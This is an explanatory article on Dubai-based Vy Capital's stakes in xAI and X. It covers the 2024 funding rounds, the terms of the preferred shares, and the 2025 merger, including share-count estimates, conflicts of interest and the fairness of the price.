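# Vy Capital's investment in xAI, from the 2024 funding rounds through the merger with X

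## Vy Capital and its stakes in Musk's companies before 2024

Vy Capital is a small investment firm in Dubai. Most of its assets are shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. It has also backed Musk's tunnelling company, his brain-implant company, his 2022 purchase of Twitter, and xAI, the artificial-intelligence company he announced in 2023. Vy invested in both of xAI's large funding rounds in 2024. In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, and Vy owned stakes in both companies at the time. SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. Vy says very little in public, so most of what follows comes from other people's filings and press reports.

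### The firm

Alexander Tamas runs Vy. The Berggruen Institute's short biography, *Alexander Tamas*, describes him as a German national who worked on technology mergers at Goldman Sachs and then became a partner at DST, an investment firm that bought early stakes in internet companies. The investments he led at DST included Facebook, Airbnb, Spotify, Alibaba and Twitter, so he knew Twitter long before Musk tried to buy it.

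Sources disagree about when Vy was founded and by whom. Altss' *Vy Capital*, an investor database entry, gives the year as 2014 and says Vy has been registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as an investment adviser since then. Another online profile, also headed *Vy Capital*, gives 2013 and names two founders, Tamas and Mateusz Szeszkowski, both formerly of Goldman Sachs. Gilad's (2026) *The secret fund that invested in Musk and grew rich on SpaceX's listing*, a Hebrew article in the Israeli business daily Globes, names Tamas and John Hering instead. The dates are easy to reconcile, since a firm can exist for a year before it registers, but the difference in founders is harder to explain. Hering may have joined later and taken the title of founding partner, but this is a guess.

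Vy has its office in the DIFC, Dubai's financial district, and invests mainly in internet and software companies, according to DubaiBeat (2022). It employs dozens of people, but its core investment team has only four members, according to *Elon Musk’s quietest investor has built a $40B SpaceX stake* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times.

Vy mostly manages money for outside investors. The Berggruen Institute's biography mentions endowments and institutions, and gives an undated total of well over $5 billion. The profile that gives 2013 as the founding year calls Vy a family office, meaning a firm that manages one family's wealth, and puts its assets at $15 billion. That label fits poorly with the other evidence. Vy registered as an adviser, which US rules generally don't require of true family offices. Stanciuc also reports that Vy has returned $4.6 billion to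 its investors and stopped accepting money from new outside investors only in 2025.

Vy buys into a few companies and keeps the shares. According to the biography, it aims to hold leading technology companies "for decades". This partly explains why the portfolio is so lopsided. A fund that owns ten companies and never sells will end up dominated by whichever one grows most, even if it started with equal amounts in each. At Vy that company was SpaceX, of which it held about 3.4% in September 2026. It is much less clear how concentrated the portfolio was at the start, when Tamas and his partners were choosing the companies.

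### From SpaceX to Twitter

Stanciuc reports that Vy first bought SpaceX shares in 2016, at a valuation of about $15 billion. Vy also invested in Neuralink, which makes brain implants, but Stanciuc does not give the date or amount of that investment.

Vy's investment in The Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling business, is better documented. In April 2022 DubaiBeat reported that Vy and a consortium had put $675 million into the company, in a round that valued it at $5.675 billion. The report does not give Vy's share of the $675 million.

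Two weeks later a Vy investment came with an exact figure attached. Musk had agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion, and on 5 May 2022 he disclosed the outside investors who had promised to help pay. He did so in an amendment to his Schedule 13D, a form that US law requires from anyone who holds a large block of a listed company's shares. TechEconomy reproduced the table from the filing, and it shows "VyCapital" with a commitment of $700,000,000. Axios' *Elon Musk raises $7 billion in new funding for Twitter buyout* (2022) printed the same list with the same figure for Vy. (The two copies differ by $10 million on another investor, Aliya Capital Partners.)

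The widely quoted $700 million is correct as the amount Vy committed. Only the trust of Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison ($1 billion) and the venture-capital firm Sequoia ($800 million) committed more new money. Vy committed more than the cryptocurrency exchange Binance ($500 million) and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ($400 million), and more than twice as much as the fund manager Fidelity. The 18 commitments total about $5.24 billion, of which Vy's share was 13%.

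Vy ranks third among outside backers only if Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia is left out. He already owned Twitter shares and agreed to keep them in the company instead of taking cash. Reuters' *Musk Secures Over $7 Billion Funding From Investors Including Larry Ellison* put that stake at $1.89 billion and included it in a total of $7.14 billion. When the stake is counted, Alwaleed ranks first and Vy fourth.

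Vy made its commitment in May, and the purchase closed in October. Stanciuc counts Vy among those who financed the deal, so it did pay, but the final amount is uncertain. If Vy paid in full, the sum was large for a firm of its size, at 14% of its assets using the biography's figure of $5 billion, or about 5% using the other profile's $15 billion. Neither figure has a date, so the true proportion in 2022 may lie outside that range.

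In return, Vy received shares in X Holdings, the private company through which Musk and his co-investors owned Twitter. Those shares later gave Vy an interest in xAI.

### xAI and the terms of its shares

Musk founded xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Musk’s xAI Buys X at $33 Billion Valuation*, and announced it that July. Its first product, the chatbot Grok, came out in November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that xAI had trained Grok on data from X, and that X users could get it by subscribing to Premium+, which started at $16 a month in the United States. xAI therefore depended on X for both training data and customers from its first months, although the two companies had separate shareholders.

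xAI raised money by selling preferred shares, in batches that it called Series A, Series B and so on. An invented example shows how such shares work.

Suppose a start-up has 8 million common shares, the ordinary kind that founders and staff hold. A fund wants to invest $10 million. The two sides agree that the company is worth $40 million before the money arrives, and this is the pre-money valuation. It makes each share worth $5, so the fund's $10 million buys 2 million new shares. The company now has its old value plus $10 million in cash, which gives a post-money valuation of $50 million, and the fund owns 2 million of 10 million shares, or 20%. (The Boring Company's round works the same way. If $5.675 billion was the value after the investment, as DubaiBeat's wording suggests, then the value before it was exactly $5 billion.)

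The fund holds preferred shares, which protect it if the start-up does badly. If the start-up sells for $15 million, a fifth of the price is $3 million, but the fund may take back its original $10 million first, leaving $5 million for everyone else. If the start-up sells for $200 million, the fund does better by converting its preferred shares into common shares and taking a fifth, $40 million. The two choices pay the same at $50 million, the post-money valuation at which the fund invested. xAI's preferred shares worked the same way. Their holders could claim either the original issue price plus any declared but unpaid dividends, or the value of their shares after conversion, whichever was greater.

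Suppose that a larger company buys the start-up and pays with its own shares. The parties value each of the start-up's shares at $10 and each of the buyer's at $40. The exchange ratio is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25, so holders get a quarter of a new share for each old one, and the fund's 2 million shares become 500,000. In a purchase of this kind, the headline valuations matter only in proportion to each other, so values of $20 and $80 would have given the fund the same share of the combined company. If the ratio is skewed, someone who owns shares in both companies recovers through one holding some of what they lose on the other.

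### X's quarter of xAI

In November 2023 Musk said that equity investors in X would own 25% of xAI, Fortune reported the following month. A year later Teslarati, citing the Financial Times, wrote that the backers of the Twitter purchase had received a quarter of xAI's shares. Neither report makes clear whether the investors would hold xAI shares in their own names.

X held 250 million of the 1,000 million Series A shares that xAI had issued. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that SpaceX filed in June 2026 before selling shares to the public, includes a table that lists only 750 million of these shares as outstanding, with a note giving the number issued. By then SpaceX owned both xAI and X, and its accounts treated them as one group, so the number outstanding left out the xAI shares that X held.

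That is exactly a quarter of Series A, which matches Musk's figure too closely to be a coincidence. The table lists 750 million shares at the end of both 2024 and 2025, so X still held the block after both of xAI's 2024 rounds and had not distributed it to Vy and its other investors.

X's 250 million shares were a quarter of xAI's 1,000 million Series A shares, but apparently only about 17% of the company. In May 2024 Musk wrote that xAI had been worth $18 billion before its new investment (Fortune, 2024), and SpaceX gives the price of the Series B shares sold in that round as $11.97. Dividing the valuation by the price gives about 1,504 million shares, which suggests that xAI had other shares besides Series A.

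The missing 500 million or so were presumably common shares and shares set aside for staff, which investors usually count when they agree a price. Musk's statement may still have been correct when he made it, since xAI may have created more shares in the six months between the promise and the Series B. The $18 billion is also a round number from a social-media post. The filing supports only the narrower claim that X got a quarter of xAI's first series of preferred shares, and "25% of xAI" looks too high by the spring of 2024.

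Vy had an indirect interest in the xAI shares held by X, but it did not own them and so could not sell or convert them. To sell that interest, Vy would have had to sell its shares in X Holdings, a private company, to a buyer who would also be taking on a stake in the social network.

X, not Vy, held the votes on X's block of shares, and Musk controlled X. SpaceX describes Series A shares as carrying ten votes each, and shares of each later series as carrying one. That description covers the terms in force from March 2025, and the original terms may have differed.

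X's debts also mattered, because a company has to pay its lenders before its shareholders. The loans on X's side of the group stood at about $12.5 billion at the end of 2024. The Series A shares gave X a first claim on xAI's assets, but investors in X ranked behind X's lenders and had no preference of their own over the money those shares might bring in.

Vy's indirect interest can be estimated only roughly. Subtracting $12.5 billion of debt from Twitter's $44 billion price leaves about $31.5 billion from shareholders, assuming the loans of 2024 were about as large as the original borrowing. Vy's $700 million commitment is 2.2% of that. The same percentage of X's block is about 5.5 million Series A shares, worth $5.5 million at the Series A price of $1.00 and about $66 million at the Series B price. The estimate also assumes that Vy paid its whole commitment and that every investor got the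 same terms, and it could be off by a good deal. Even at the Series B price, the interest would have been worth less than a tenth of what Vy had promised for Twitter.

Vy's earlier investment in X had also given it a small indirect stake in xAI at no extra cost. X investors who wanted a larger stake, or preferred shares in their own name, had to buy shares directly from xAI. Fortune lists Vy among those who did so in May 2024.

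## The two 2024 funding rounds and what they paid for

xAI sold about $13 billion of preferred shares in 2024, in two rounds seven months apart, and named Vy as an investor in both. Neither company has published how much Vy paid. The price, the number of shares and the rights attached to them are all on record.

### Series B

On 26 May 2024 xAI announced a $6 billion Series B round and named seven investors: Valor Equity Partners, Vy, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Prince Alwaleed, and Kingdom Holding, the Saudi investment company he leads. All seven had backed Musk's purchase of Twitter. Fidelity was on Musk's 2022 list of investors in that deal, and The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI*, a Financial Times story, names the others as backers. The story puts xAI's value at $18 billion before the investment and $24 billion after it. In January the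 Financial Times had reported talks on a round of up to $6 billion, and Musk had replied on X that the company was "not raising capital".

xAI in fact raised more than it announced. SpaceX lists 584.9 million Series B shares at $11.97 each, which comes to $7.0 billion. Neither SpaceX nor xAI has explained the extra billion.

It could be money xAI had already raised, since start-ups sometimes take money early and turn it into shares at the next round. In December 2023, xAI was seeking $1 billion and had raised nearly $135 million of it, according to *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* (Wagner, 2023). But that $1 billion looks like Series A, since 1,000 million shares at $1.00 come to exactly that sum. SpaceX's accounts also show $750 million of preferred shares issued in 2023, which matches the Series A shares held by investors other than X.

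More likely, xAI kept selling Series B shares after the announcement. Awesome Capital (2024), a blog drawing on a MarketWatch report, mentions a May 2024 filing in which xAI disclosed $5 billion from 139 investors. The round would then have grown from $5 billion in the filing to $6 billion in the announcement and $7 billion at closing. Kingdom Holding later gave xAI's Series B valuation as $25 billion, not $24 billion, which matches $18 billion plus $7 billion. The preferred shares issued in 2024 total 862 million, exactly the number in Series B and Series C together, so all of the Series B shares date from that year.

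### Series C and its valuation

xAI filed notice of its next round on 5 December 2024 and announced it on 23 December. This was Series C, and here the announced $6 billion agrees with the accounts, which show 277.1 million shares at $21.65.

xAI (2024) named twelve investors this time, and added the chip makers Nvidia and AMD as "strategic investors". Vy, Valor, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity and Kingdom Holding were all on the list again. The names that had not appeared in May were:

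- the fund manager BlackRock and the bank Morgan Stanley
- the venture-capital firm Lightspeed
- MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor
- the sovereign wealth funds of Oman and Qatar
- Nvidia and AMD

Some of these investors may already have held xAI shares. xAI had named only seven of its at least 139 Series B investors, and Firstpost describes the Qatari fund as an existing investor.

Reports of the Series C valuation vary. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Wraps Up $6 Billion in Funding in Latest Round* (2024) put it at more than $40 billion. Kingdom Holding Company (2024) gave $45 billion, up 80% from $25 billion, but did not specify whether the $45 billion included the new money.

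The share prices suggest that xAI's $45 billion valuation at Series C did not include the $6 billion raised in that round. xAI had an estimated 1,504 million shares before Series B, which added 584.9 million, for a total of about 2,089 million. At the Series C price of $21.65, those shares were worth about $45 billion, and the new money brought the total to about $51 billion. For $45 billion to be the value after the round, xAI would have had to cancel nearly 290 million shares between the two rounds, and nothing suggests that it did. The estimate assumes that Musk's round figure of $18 billion for the company's value before Series B is accurate, and that xAI created few other shares in the seven months between the rounds.

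| | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 26 May 2024 | 23 December 2024 |
| Shares sold | 584.9 million | 277.1 million |
| Price per share | $11.97 | $21.65 |
| Total raised | $7.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Value before the round | $18 billion | about $45 billion |
| Value after the round | about $25 billion | about $51 billion |
| Part of the company sold | about 28% | about 12% |

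### Who was allowed to buy

People familiar with the Series B talks told the Financial Times that investors in Musk's other companies, including X and SpaceX, were given the chance to invest before anyone else. Vy qualified as an investor in both. Only one source, an unnamed investor in the round, said that xAI had also shut out investors who had raised questions about problems at Musk's other ventures.

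The rule may have been stricter for Series C. Weights & Biases' *xAI Quietly Raises Another $6 Billion*, a post on a software company's site, cites reports that only earlier xAI investors and backers of the Twitter purchase could take part. The post is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the first-refusal account and with the smaller number of investors. The Series C filing shows 97, according to Bloomberg Law, compared with 139 in the May filing. Nvidia and AMD's participation is harder to explain under this rule, unless they had bought a few shares earlier or xAI made an exception for its suppliers.

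So Vy's earlier investments probably helped it get into xAI. This access was worth something by the end of the year, as a Series B share had risen 81% on paper between May and December. Each series had one issue price, and SpaceX describes no special class of share for Musk's earlier backers, so Vy's access does not imply that it got a better price than other investors.

### How much Vy invested

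No figure for Vy's investment in either round appears to be public. xAI's *Form D* (2024), a notice that companies file when they sell shares privately in the United States, covers Series C. It gives the total raised and the number of investors but does not name them. The smallest stake was $77,593, so being one of the 97 investors does not imply a large investment. Stanciuc gives no sum for xAI either.

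Kingdom Holding, which is listed on the Saudi stock exchange, did disclose to the exchange that it had invested $400 million in Series B and another $400 million in Series C, as reported in Argaam's *KHC acquires stake in xAI for SAR 1.5B* (2024). At the issue prices, that bought about 33.4 million Series B shares and 18.5 million Series C shares, or roughly 2.2% of xAI after Series C. The shares cost $800 million in total and were worth about $1.12 billion at the Series C price.

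Vy could have invested more than Kingdom Holding or far less. xAI's Series B announcement lists investors in non-alphabetical order, with Vy second, after Valor, and Kingdom Holding last. If the list is ordered by investment size, Vy invested at least $400 million. But the order may instead reflect closeness to Musk or be arbitrary. The Series C list is alphabetical, so its order doesn't indicate how much each investor contributed.

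No total is available, but every $100 million that Vy put into Series B bought about 8.4 million shares, and every $100 million in Series C bought about 4.6 million. Vy may also have bought Series A shares directly in 2023, when they cost $1.00, but xAI has not published a list of those buyers.

### Rights attached to the shares

Under the terms in force from March 2025, shareholders had a first claim of at least $11.97 for each Series B share and at least $21.65 for each Series C share if xAI was sold or wound up.

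Most later series of SpaceX's preferred shares are paid before earlier ones. The description of xAI's shares gives no such order, so Series A, B and C probably ranked equally.

After Series C, the preferred holders' claims came to about $14 billion, counting the Series A shares that X held. xAI could have lost almost three quarters of its $51 billion value and still repaid them all in full, as long as it had no large debts to pay first. This was good protection against a moderate failure, and Vy's shares in X Holdings had nothing similar.

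The dividend mattered less because preferred holders were entitled to it only if the board declared it, and undeclared dividends did not carry over to later years. The rate was 5% of the issue price a year, or $0.60 on a Series B share and $1.08 on a Series C share. xAI had declared no dividends by the end of 2025.

The Series B and C investors supplied more than 90% of the money raised from preferred shares but held about 8% of the votes attached to them. Their share of all votes was even smaller, because common shares also carried votes. Each Series A share had ten votes, while shares in later series had one. Series A shares had also cost $1.00 each, compared with $11.97 for Series B, so a dollar spent on Series A bought about 120 times as many votes as a dollar spent on Series B.

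This also affected the protection against losses. Holders could convert their own preferred shares into common shares at any time, but xAI's rules allowed all the preferred shares to convert at once if holders of enough of the preferred votes agreed in writing. Converted shares lose their first claim on the money. SpaceX does not give the required percentage or say whether each series had to agree separately. If all the series voted together, the Series A holders could have decided the matter without Vy. The question never arose, because the shares were exchanged for SpaceX stock in 2026.

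### The public benefit status

Musk set xAI up as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider the public as well as its shareholders. Its stated purpose, according to The Decoder, was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report on the results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar status.

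xAI gave the status up in May 2024, the month in which it announced Series B. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports the change from a CNBC story and records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. Few people noticed at the time. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation a year later.

There is no public evidence that Vy or any other investor asked for the change or made it a condition of the round. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the new investors did, and they had a possible motive, since a company without the extra duty can put returns first more freely. But Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at the time, as MediaPost points out, and xAI may have had reasons of its own that it never gave.

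### Grok and Colossus

xAI gave similar plans for the money in both rounds: products, computing infrastructure and research. By the first round it had already released Grok-1 on X and published the model for others to use. It had also announced Grok-1.5, which could handle longer texts, and Grok-1.5V, which could interpret images.

Between the two rounds, xAI released Grok 2, the Aurora image generator, and a service that let outside developers build on its models. It also added web search to Grok on X. Grok 3 was still in training when xAI announced the Series C round, and it came out in February 2025.

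The largest project of the period was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. It started with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI models. By xAI's account, the whole system was running in 122 days, and the first work started 19 days after the first servers arrived. xAI said such projects usually take several years. In December 2024 it planned to double Colossus to 200,000 GPUs "soon", and the Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced an expansion to at least one million.

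SpaceX's accounts show that purchases of property and equipment across SpaceX, xAI and X rose from $4.4 billion in 2023 to $11.2 billion in 2024. That total includes rockets and satellites, so Colossus can account for only part of the increase. Vy's money cannot be traced to particular chips. Nvidia may have received some of its Series C investment back as payment for chips, since xAI was buying them in very large numbers.

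### The gas turbine dispute

xAI powered the first Colossus site partly with gas turbines, and local opponents argued that it was running them illegally. Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*, reported that the company had operated as many as 35 for months without pollution controls. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines.

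The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed on 16 July on behalf of the civil-rights organisation NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green. According to NAACP (2025), the appeal challenged both the new permit and the department's handling of the turbines that had run without a permit.

xAI called the appeal "baseless" and "politically driven" in a statement to the Memphis television station WREG. It said that the 15 turbines would make the site the lowest-emitting of its type in the United States, and that it had already taken all the temporary turbines there out of service. The first claim was about the permanent turbines, so it did not answer the complaint about what the temporary ones had emitted.

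The county's Air Pollution Control Board heard the case on 15 December 2025 and upheld the permit six to one, Tri-State Defender reported. The legal dispute was over whether temporary turbines needed a permit. The health department had treated them as exempt for 364 days. Its lawyer told the board that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised that they didn't need one, and xAI's lawyer called the law "clear as mud". The Southern Environmental Law Center said afterwards that the board had dismissed the appeal without considering the merits.

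The EPA's position became less helpful to xAI in January 2026, when the agency confirmed that large gas turbines like xAI's require construction and air permits, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Earthjustice is a law group on the opponents' side, and its account comes from a separate case over the turbines that power Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre. Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports that a federal judge in Mississippi has refused to dismiss that case. The board's December vote is the latest known decision on the first site, and the permit for the 15 turbines there stands.

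## The March 2025 merger of xAI and X, with Vy on both sides

On 10 February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.375 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The bidders were xAI, Vy Fund III LP and five other investment firms, according to Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

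On 28 March 2025, Musk announced that xAI had bought X entirely with shares. Vy already held shares in both companies. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). A new company, xAI Holdings, became the owner of both.

### The exchange of shares

Neither company published the exchange ratio at the time. Months later Davis (2025), in *All in the Family*, a review of the deal by an analyst at the valuation firm Mercer Capital, still could not say how many new shares X's owners had received. SpaceX gave the terms in its 2026 prospectus:

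- Each X Holdings common share became 2.776 common shares of xAI Holdings.
- Each xAI common share became one common share of xAI Holdings.
- Each xAI preferred share became one preferred share of the same series, except for the block of Series A shares that X owned.

An investor with 1,000 X Holdings shares and 1,000 Series B shares therefore ended up with 2,776 common shares and 1,000 Series B shares in the same company. Vy held a similar mix. If the company failed, its xAI shares kept their first claim on the money, ahead of the common shares it received for its Twitter investment.

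The ratio also gives a rough price for each share. xAI had an estimated 2,366 million shares after Series C, so at a value of $80 billion each share was worth about $33.80. An X Holdings share was worth 2.776 times as much, or about $94. At that price, X's $33 billion value equaled about 352 million shares, which became about 976 million shares of xAI Holdings.

By Musk's figures, X's owners received 33/113 of the combined company, or 29%, and xAI's owners received 71%. Davis gives the same split. But X also owned 250 million xAI shares, which after the merger belonged to a company inside the group. Excluding those shares, X's investors held about 976 million of 3,092 million shares, or nearly 32%. The higher percentage was not an extra gain for them, assuming the $33 billion price already included the value of X's xAI shares.

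A later share sale supports this count. xAI sold its next series of preferred shares, Series D, for $36.56 each in 2025. Multiplying that price by 3,092 million shares gives $113 billion, the combined value Musk had announced. The match could be partly luck, since the count is an estimate.

### What Vy's Twitter investment was worth

At the merger price, Vy's stake in X was worth an estimated $710 million, close to the $700 million it had promised in 2022. Vy accounted for 2.2% of the roughly $31.5 billion that shareholders put into the Twitter purchase. X sold about $1 billion of new shares in early 2025, which left about $32 billion of the $33 billion for the earlier investors, so Vy's 2.2% was worth about $710 million. That equals about 21 million common shares of xAI Holdings.

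This estimate assumes that Vy paid its full commitment, kept all its shares and bought none of the new ones, and that every investor in 2022 paid the same price. It also ignores shares that X gave to its staff. SpaceX's accounts show that X granted stock awards to all employees in March 2023, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

About a quarter of the $710 million came from the xAI shares that X owned. The rest came from Vy's stake in the social network, whose estimated value had recovered substantially in a few months. Fidelity's valuations of its own X shares are the best record of this. One Fidelity fund had paid $19.66 million for its stake and valued it at $5.5 million at the end of July 2024 (Morris, 2024, *X is now worth less than 25% of what Elon Musk paid*). Fortune (2024) reported that Fidelity's valuation then fell to almost 79% below the purchase price before recovering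 to nearly 72% below it in October.

By February 2025 the stake was worth $13.30 million, according to Jackson (2025), in *Elon Musk's xAI Acquires X in $45B Deal to 'Unlock Immense Potential'*. Jackson does not name the fund, but the amount fits the same one. Applying these valuations to Vy's $700 million gives:

| Date | Basis | Estimated value of Vy's stake in X |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fidelity's valuation | $200 million |
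| February 2025 | Fidelity's valuation | $470 million |
| March 2025 | Merger price | $710 million |

Vy received shares in a private company, so it could not easily turn the $710 million into cash. Even at that price, it had earned almost nothing in the 29 months since the Twitter purchase closed.

### Why owning both companies mattered

If the price of X was too high, X's owners gained at the expense of xAI's owners, so an investor in both companies gained on its X stake and lost on its xAI stake.

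If X was really worth $22 billion, roughly what Fidelity's February valuation implies, and xAI was worth the full $80 billion, the combined company would be worth $102 billion. X's owners would get 29% of it, or nearly $30 billion, for a company worth $22 billion, and xAI's owners would lose the difference of almost $8 billion. An investor with 2% of each company would neither gain nor lose, but one with 2% of only X would gain about $155 million, and one with 2% of only xAI would lose the same amount.

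An investor's gain is the amount transferred multiplied by the difference between their percentage of X and their percentage of xAI. Vy owned a little over 2% of X by the estimate above, so it would have broken even with roughly 2% of xAI. Kingdom Holding had paid $800 million for about that much in the two 2024 rounds. To own the same share, Vy would have needed to invest a similar sum in those rounds, or around $50 million in Series A shares in 2023.

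If Vy's direct stake in xAI was smaller than that, which seems likely for a firm of its size, Vy was better off with a high price for X, though a loss on its xAI shares would still have offset an unknown part of the gain.

### Conflicts of interest

Musk controlled both companies, and both used the same advisers. Sullivan & Cromwell's announcement, *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025), lists Musk, xAI and X as the law firm's clients in the deal. Morgan Stanley was financial adviser to both companies. It had also advised Musk on the Twitter purchase and led the group of banks that lent him money for it. The bank was also a named investor in xAI's Series C.

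Techdirt, a technology blog, compares this to one lawyer representing both the plaintiff and the defendant while also acting as the judge. It argues that Musk used the merger to move disappointed Twitter investors into a fashionable AI company. Its criticism of the advisers is fair, but it goes too far in calling Morgan Stanley the lead holder of X's debt. In the Reuters report *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, Bensinger quotes a source who said the banks had sold those loans the month before the merger. Morgan Stanley therefore had much less to lose by then if X failed.

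When companies have the same controlling owner, each board can reduce such conflicts by appointing a committee of directors who have no stake in the other company and letting it hire its own bank and lawyers. The boards can also let minority shareholders vote separately, or pay for a fairness opinion, a bank's formal statement that a price is fair to shareholders. Davis did not know whether either board had set up a committee, and thought Morgan Stanley had probably not issued a fairness opinion.

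SpaceX's accounts don't provide an independent check on the price either. They treat the merger as a transaction between companies under common control and combine the two companies' past results as if they had always been one company.

### Whether the price was fair

The price was $45 billion including debt, compared with the $44 billion Musk had paid for Twitter. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that this was not a coincidence. Musk might have wanted to slightly exceed what he had paid, even though X's business was now much smaller. Davis puts its revenue at $2.9 billion in 2024, down from $5.1 billion in 2021.

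X's reported EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) had risen, though, from an adjusted $818 million in 2021, when it was still Twitter, to $1.2 billion in 2024. Davis describes the recent figures as "heavily adjusted", and EBITDA leaves out interest, X's largest problem. SpaceX, xAI and X together had $1.58 billion of interest expense in 2024. X's loans made up about nine-tenths of the group's debt and finance leases, so X's share of the interest was probably larger than its EBITDA.

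Davis values X at 20 times its EBITDA, using the last quarter of 2024 multiplied by four. But that multiple leaves out X's debt, because it is based on $32 billion, the value of X's shares before its 2025 share sale. The multiple is 28 with the full $45 billion, and about 38 if EBITDA for the whole of 2024 is also used. 38 times EBITDA is a very high price for a social network that had lost more than 40% of its revenue.

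X's xAI shares account for part of this. Davis estimates that X owned 12% of xAI, worth $9.6 billion at the merger price. Going by the share counts, the stake was a little under 11%, or about $8.5 billion. Without those shares, the price of the social network was about $36.5 billion including debt, 17% less than Musk paid in 2022. That is still about 30 times EBITDA for 2024, the same multiple Davis gives for the original purchase.

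X's lenders and investors had also become more optimistic before the merger. The banks had held about $13 billion of X's loans for two years because they could sell them only at a large loss, but in early 2025 they sold them at modest discounts. Turner (2025), in *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation*, cites a forecast that X's advertising sales would grow 16.5% in 2025, their first increase since Musk took over. Turner also reports that X's sale of nearly $1 billion of new shares valued it at about the 2022 price.

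The loan sale is the better evidence, because the buyers were outsiders risking their own money. But it shows only that they expected X to repay its debts, which X could do even if its shares were worth less than $33 billion. Musk reportedly bought some of the new shares himself, so Davis puts the share sale in a "gray zone".

xAI's own price needs the same scrutiny, since the ownership split depended on both values. Series C had valued xAI at about $51 billion in December 2024. The merger valued it at 57% more three months later. Press reports in February described a new round at about $75 billion, and Bensinger cites one saying that xAI had already raised $10 billion at that value. SpaceX's list of xAI's preferred shares contains no series at a matching price, so the round probably never closed in that form.

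The table shows roughly what X's owners would have received under different values for the two companies.

| | xAI at $80 billion (merger) | xAI at $51 billion (Series C) |
|---|---|---|
| **X at $33 billion (merger)** | 29% | 39% |
| **X at $22 billion (Fidelity, February 2025)** | 22% | 30% |

Musk raised both companies' values by similar proportions, so the increases barely changed how the merged company was split. Using Fidelity's valuation of X and the Series C value of xAI gives X's owners 30%, almost the same share as they got in the merger. The split therefore looks more reasonable than either headline price.

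xAI's investors could still object that their company had a better claim to its increase. It had released Grok 3 in February, and buyers were apparently willing to discuss $75 billion. If xAI really was worth that much and X was worth $22 billion, X's owners should have received about 23%. Fidelity's figure for X is an estimate too, and it had more than doubled in four months, so it could have been lagging behind a quick recovery. On balance the terms probably favoured X's owners, but the evidence is too thin to show that they were plainly unfair.

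### What investors said, and whether they voted

Musk did not ask investors to approve the merger, according to an unnamed xAI investor quoted by Bensinger. He told them that the two companies had been working closely and that the deal would integrate Grok further into X. The investor was not surprised and saw the merger as Musk consolidating his control.

A vote would have made little difference. Davis describes Musk as the majority shareholder of both companies, and Vy's Series B and C shares carried only one vote each. Vy could have blocked the deal only if the boards had given minority shareholders a separate vote and enough of them had voted with Vy.

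Vy seems to have made no public comment on the merger. Prince Alwaleed, who also owned shares in both companies, said he had requested it and expected his group's investments to be worth $4 billion to $5 billion afterward. His Twitter stake was about 6% of the shareholders' money in 2022, while Kingdom Holding owned only about 2% of xAI, so he stood to gain from a high price for X more clearly than Vy did.

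ARK Invest's *Vertical Integration In AI* (2025), a newsletter from another investor in both companies, argued that the merger gave xAI direct control over X's data and a way to reach its users. ARK had bought more X shares in the first quarter of 2025, which became xAI Holdings shares, according to Teslarati's *Ark Invest sees potential in xAI as the world adopts more AI*. ARK's argument is plausible, but xAI was already training Grok on X's data and selling Grok to X's users before the merger. Ownership made that access more secure, and it let xAI cut off rival AI companies, as an analyst quoted by Turner pointed out.

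Bloomberg Law headlined its 2025 article on the merger *Musk's XAI Deal Offers an Unexpected Win for X Investors*. That description fits Vy's Twitter stake, which, based on Fidelity's figures, had been worth less than a third of its cost five months earlier.

### Lawsuits and Nevada law

No shareholder had sued over the merger by the summer of 2025, according to Davis, and no later lawsuit over its price appears to be public. Davis suggests that all the shareholders may have signed agreements to support the deal, but there is no direct evidence of this. Many large investors also owned shares in both companies, so they had less to recover in court.

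The closest precedent is Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar-panel company. Musk owned about 22% of each company, and Tesla shareholders sued, arguing that he had used Tesla to rescue SolarCity. A Delaware court ruled for Musk in 2022. It applied the "entire fairness" test, under which a court examines both the price and how the parties reached it.

Shareholders of xAI and X would have had a harder case because both were Nevada companies. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' legal liability, explains the difference in an article about SpaceX's later purchase of xAI. In Nevada, shareholders who sue a controlling owner must plausibly allege knowing misconduct, and unfair dealing alone is not enough. If a committee of disinterested directors approved the transaction, the law also presumes that the controlling owner did nothing wrong. Neither xAI nor X has said it had such a committee,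 so that presumption may not have applied to the 2025 merger. Vy would still have had to show that Musk knowingly did wrong, and on the estimates above it may well have gained from the price he set.

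## Vy's holding after SpaceX bought xAI, 2025 to 2026

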